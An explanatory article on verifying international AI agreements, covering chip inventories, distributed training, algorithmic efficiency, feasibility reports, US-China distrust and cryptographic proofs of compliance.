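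Other features make chips harder to count. They are small, give off no radiation, and look like any other computer equipment from a distance. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find.

The stock of AI chips also changes much faster than an arsenal. Analysts estimated that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, up from half a million the year before, so an inventory could be badly out of date within months. But fast replacement would also make undiscovered old chips matter less, because new chips, which inspectors could register at the factory, would gradually make up most of the world's compute. Scher and Thiergart think it would take more than a year for new chips to become a large part of the stock.

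Another difficulty is that developers are learning to train a single model across several data centers. As they get better at this, an agreement that ignored small sites would become less effective, because developers could combine several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each. Including small sites would require many more inspections and intrude more on ordinary businesses.

Better algorithms may be the hardest problem in the long run, since they reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed for a particular ability halved every year (an invented rate), then after three years 10,000 hidden chips could do what had once taken 80,000, and inspectors would need an accounting method eight times as precise to give the same protection. Hidden tanks don't become more capable in this way. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't prevent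 violations indefinitely, but could give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defenses.

### The argument over feasibility

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report, concludes that even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could check AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Governments have not yet made that effort. States could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but others would need major investment.

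*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model, would not be enough. A complete chip count would likewise not prove compliance, since a country could declare every chip and still use them for something the agreement bans. But without a reliable count, nobody could tell whether monitoring the use of declared chips covered most of a country's AI work.

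There is also a political objection. Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* say that Beijing has a long record of deception in arms control and would use talks mainly to complain about export controls. The only round of US-Chinese AI talks under the Biden administration, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. But verification is meant for countries that distrust each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they inspected each other's missile bases.

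Supporters reply that the checks could be designed to work between parties that distrust each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the goal as making claims about AI provable, so that nobody has to rely on assertions and documents. Writers in Lawfare, a website on national security law, point to cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. A company could, for example, show it had followed a rule while keeping its model secret.

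These methods could remove one of the strongest reasons for refusing inspection. They would help less with checking an inventory, because they can only prove things about the data and machines that a government or company submits. Even with a perfect proof about 200 listed data centers, inspectors would still have to look for unlisted ones.
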